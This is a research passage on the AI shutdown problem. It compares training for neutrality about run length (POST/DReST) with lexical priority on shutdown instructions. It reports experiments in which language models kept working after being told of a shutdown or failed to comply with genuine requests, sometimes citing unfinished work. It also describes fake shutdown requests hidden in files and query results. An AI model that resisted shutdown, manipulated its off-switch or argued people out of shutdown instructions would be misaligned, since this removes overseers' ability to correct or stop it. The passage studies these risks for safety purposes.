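DReST moved all four models in the predicted direction but did not make them neutral. A neutral agent would never give something up for a later shutdown, however large the expected gain, but the size of the gain clearly affected these models' choices. They seem to have learned some reluctance to make that trade, which a large enough gain can still outweigh.

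Added noise alone doesn't explain the change, because random answers would move every rate towards 50 per cent but not past it, and Qwen's rate on the second test fell from 62 per cent before any training to 45 per cent. The models also kept making sensible choices elsewhere. They changed the shutdown time in at least 95 per cent of answers when this raised the score at one or more lengths and lowered it at none, and in at most 8 per cent when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length.

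All these choices were hypothetical. In the questions, the models were also told to consider what they "actually want" and not only the arithmetic. A working agent may get no such reminder.

### Gains that a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST reduces performance too much. Suppose a run of two steps yields one coin and a run of five yields 100. An agent that gives each length an equal chance collects 50.5 coins on average, yet its usefulness score is still 1. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. That person mistakenly ignores how his choice affects his chance of going to jail.

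Thornley and Cullen's team accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful once they choose between lotteries. A neutral agent has a reason to start long projects because it still counts what it would achieve if it ran for a long time. It will also accept more time if it loses nothing at any run length and does better work at one of them. It won't give anything up for more time, even when a person would want it to. In the legal summary example, this refusal lowers the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1.

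That loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that spends resources to keep running whenever it expects to do more good has the motive for resisting shutdown that POST is meant to remove. The size of the loss also depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If an assistant needs another hour to finish a job, its user can extend the run without giving the assistant a reason to extend it. This works less well for an agent that has to secure its own electricity or computing time, because the developer would need to provide these another way. Cullen's team plans to measure how much such agents achieve overall, but hasn't yet done so.

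### What a request to shut down tells the agent

Thorstad also argues that the first theorem describes the wrong situation. In Thornley's model, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that the person has seen a problem, so it can change what the agent wants. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it found in the street but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to manipulating the button after a request, and that objection would violate the sixth assumption.

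Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −500 if it leads to disaster, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent gives disaster a 1 per cent probability, continuing is worth 4.9. If a request raises that probability to 10 per cent, continuing is worth −41, and the agent wants to shut down. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also implies that such an agent will try to bring about its own shutdown.

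But the request has this effect only because the agent shares the person's view of the disaster. If the agent cares only about its task and counts a disaster as 0, continuing is still worth 9 after the request. Even an agent with the right values may ignore the request if it trusts its own judgement more than the person's, as a machine does in the assistance game when it is certain of the person's utility function. POST is meant as a safeguard for agents whose values are wrong, so Thornley can't rely on the request to change their minds.

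Thorstad answers that an agent can fall short of full alignment and still care enough to stop when someone warns it of a catastrophe. Thornley argued earlier that developers can't be sure of instilling an aversion to manipulating the button. The same argument applies here, because an agent's concern for people's wishes may also be too narrow or too weak. Neither Thorstad nor Thornley has shown how likely a capable agent is to lack this concern, and that likelihood doesn't follow from the theorem.

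In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, three models kept solving problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after learning that the next one would trigger a shutdown. With instructions to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for two of them and to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening stopped the resistance in three leading models.

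In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and let seven current models check whether a request really came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. On recorded sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of these failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. These models nearly always comply with a clear request, as Thorstad would expect, but confirming that it is genuine doesn't guarantee compliance. We can infer little from stopping a coding task about what a model would do if it had much more to lose.

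### Giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority

Benavoli and colleagues keep completeness and make obeying the shutdown instruction more important than any amount of task success. They first try an ordinary utility function,

$$u=\gamma c+v,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the machine does what the person said about shutting down and 0 if it doesn't, $v$ is the value of its work, and $\gamma$ is a bonus for obeying.

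The bonus has to depend on the instruction. If the machine got the same bonus for shutting down whatever the person said, it would sometimes shut down or keep running against her wishes. The bonus also has to be larger than anything the machine could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 25 is enough when disobeying lets the machine finish two more tasks, but not three. No finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the machine would have no reason to prefer work worth 8 to work worth 3.

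Lexicographic utility solves this by keeping the two numbers separate. The machine ranks pairs $(c,v)$ as a dictionary orders words, first by $c$ and then by $v$ if there is a tie. So $(1,3)$ is better than $(0,1000)$, and $(1,8)$ is better than $(1,3)$. The machine ranks lotteries by the expected value of $c$ and breaks ties by the expected value of $v$.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that an agent can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence without continuity, and that ordered lists of utilities represent such preferences. The machine here violates continuity. It ranks $(1,8)$ above $(1,3)$, and $(1,3)$ above $(0,1000)$. But a gamble that yields $(0,1000)$ with any positive probability and $(1,8)$ otherwise has an expected $c$ below 1, so the machine ranks it below $(1,3)$.

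Continuity isn't one of the six assumptions of Thornley's theorem, though, so dropping it isn't how the design avoids the theorem. The machine obeys because its preference about shutdown follows the instruction, and lexical priority only ensures that no task outweighs that preference. The design also leaves open whether the machine would try to influence the instruction. A machine that always obeys gets $c=1$ whether or not the person tells it to shut down, but it may get more work done if she doesn't. If it compares the two cases this way, $v$ breaks the tie and the machine has a reason to talk her out of giving the instruction.

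### A risk of one in a billion

In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, each action settles whether the machine shuts down. Real actions only change the probability. Suppose a user has told her assistant to shut down at noon. Before then it could back up a week of her work, but the backup software very occasionally freezes, which raises the chance that the assistant misses the shutdown by one in a billion. If $q$ is its chance of obeying without the backup, and the backup is worth 100, the assistant compares

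$$(q-10^{-9},\;100)\quad\text{with}\quad(q,\;0).$$

The assistant would skip the backup however valuable her work was. As with the rule never to delete a user's files, tiny risks would decide almost every choice. To raise $q$ by one in a billion, the assistant might spend all morning checking its own code or buying spare equipment, and it could eventually take control of things to protect its off-switch.

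Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for rules such as "do not kill", which might forbid a robot from driving because any drive could end in a fatal accident. They consider the shutdown instruction easier to handle because it is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Such preparation makes it safer to obey, but it doesn't help the assistant with the backup, which knows exactly what the instruction means and still can't be certain of carrying it out.

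An obvious repair is to ignore small differences in the probability of obeying. Suppose the assistant ignores any difference below one in a million and considers three plans.

| Plan | Chance of blocking shutdown | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0.8 in a million | 2 |
| $C$ | 1.6 in a million | 3 |

It prefers $B$ to $A$ and $C$ to $B$, because the differences in risk are too small to count. But it prefers $A$ to $C$, because that difference is large enough to count, so its preferences form a cycle. Small risks also add up. If an assistant takes a million independent actions that each have a 0.8 in a million chance of blocking shutdown, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 55 per cent.

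A limit on a plan's total risk avoids both problems. The assistant would choose the most valuable plan whose chance of blocking shutdown is at most one in a million, or the safest plan if none meets the limit. However, this rule violates independence in the same way as a limit on harmful replies. It also gives the assistant a reason to take as much risk as the limit allows whenever extra risk makes its work more valuable, and it requires probability estimates far more accurate than an assistant is likely to have.

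If the work has a maximum value, a large finite bonus may be the better repair. Suppose the assistant's work can't be worth more than 1,000 in total, and obeying is worth 1,000,000. The assistant then never chooses certain disobedience. A one-in-a-billion risk of disobeying lowers expected value by only 0.001, so the assistant makes the backup. It never accepts a risk of more than 0.1 per cent, and a larger bonus would lower this threshold. Such an assistant satisfies continuity and all the other axioms. The argument for an infinitely strong priority therefore depends on the value of the tasks having no maximum. But a developer who uses a finite bonus has to make sure that the maximum holds for whatever task values the assistant learns.

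### What each design assumes about training

The two designs treat small risks in opposite ways. The table assumes that someone has told the agent to shut down, and that it runs longer only if it blocks the shutdown.

| Effect of an action | Neutral agent | Agent with lexical priority |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score at every length, and raises the chance of blocking shutdown | Refuses | Refuses |
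| Improves the score at every length, and raises the chance of blocking shutdown by one in a billion | Accepts | Refuses |
| Improves the score at every length, and raises the chance of blocking shutdown from 10 to 90 per cent | Accepts | Refuses |
| Lowers the score at every length, and lowers the chance of blocking shutdown by one in a billion | Refuses | Accepts |

A developer who trains a neutral agent must make sure that blocking shutdown never improves the agent's work. If the developer uses lexical priority instead, they must prevent tiny risks from determining all of the agent's choices.

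DReST needs little information about the agent's motives. The training program only has to record how long each run lasted and how well the agent did, and the agent can't easily disguise a run's length. Thornley therefore expects POST to be easier to instil than human values or an aversion to every kind of manipulation. Developers would have to give agents ways to change a run's length during training, such as asking for more time, and keep them from recognising which attempt they are on. The main assumption is that agents trained on choices between known lengths will also become neutral about lotteries. So far, the language models have become only partly neutral.

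Lexical priority requires the agent to recognise what counts as obeying, including in situations that training didn't cover. Benavoli and colleagues explain why this is hard to learn from people's choices. If the data don't record the person's instruction, the agent learns whichever preference most examples favoured, and so always prefers shutting down or always prefers continuing. If the data record the instruction but contain too few examples, the agent may obey only in some tasks. They therefore suggest building in the priority and having the agent learn only the value of the tasks.

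Nobody has shown how to build such a priority into a large neural network. Ordinary training raises a single score, and a finite penalty for disobedience produces at best a strong preference for obeying. A developer could instead put the rule in a separate program that rejects any action likely to block shutdown. That program would have to recognise decoys, misleading arguments and disobedient copies, kinds of manipulation that Thornley thinks are hard to train against.

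An agent that puts the shutdown instruction above everything else also needs a way to verify who gave it. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped for a fake request, but without the check it failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of genuine requests on one set of tasks. Under lexical priority, a convincing forgery would stop the agent whatever it was doing. POST doesn't solve this problem either, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to keep running when a stranger tries to shut it down.
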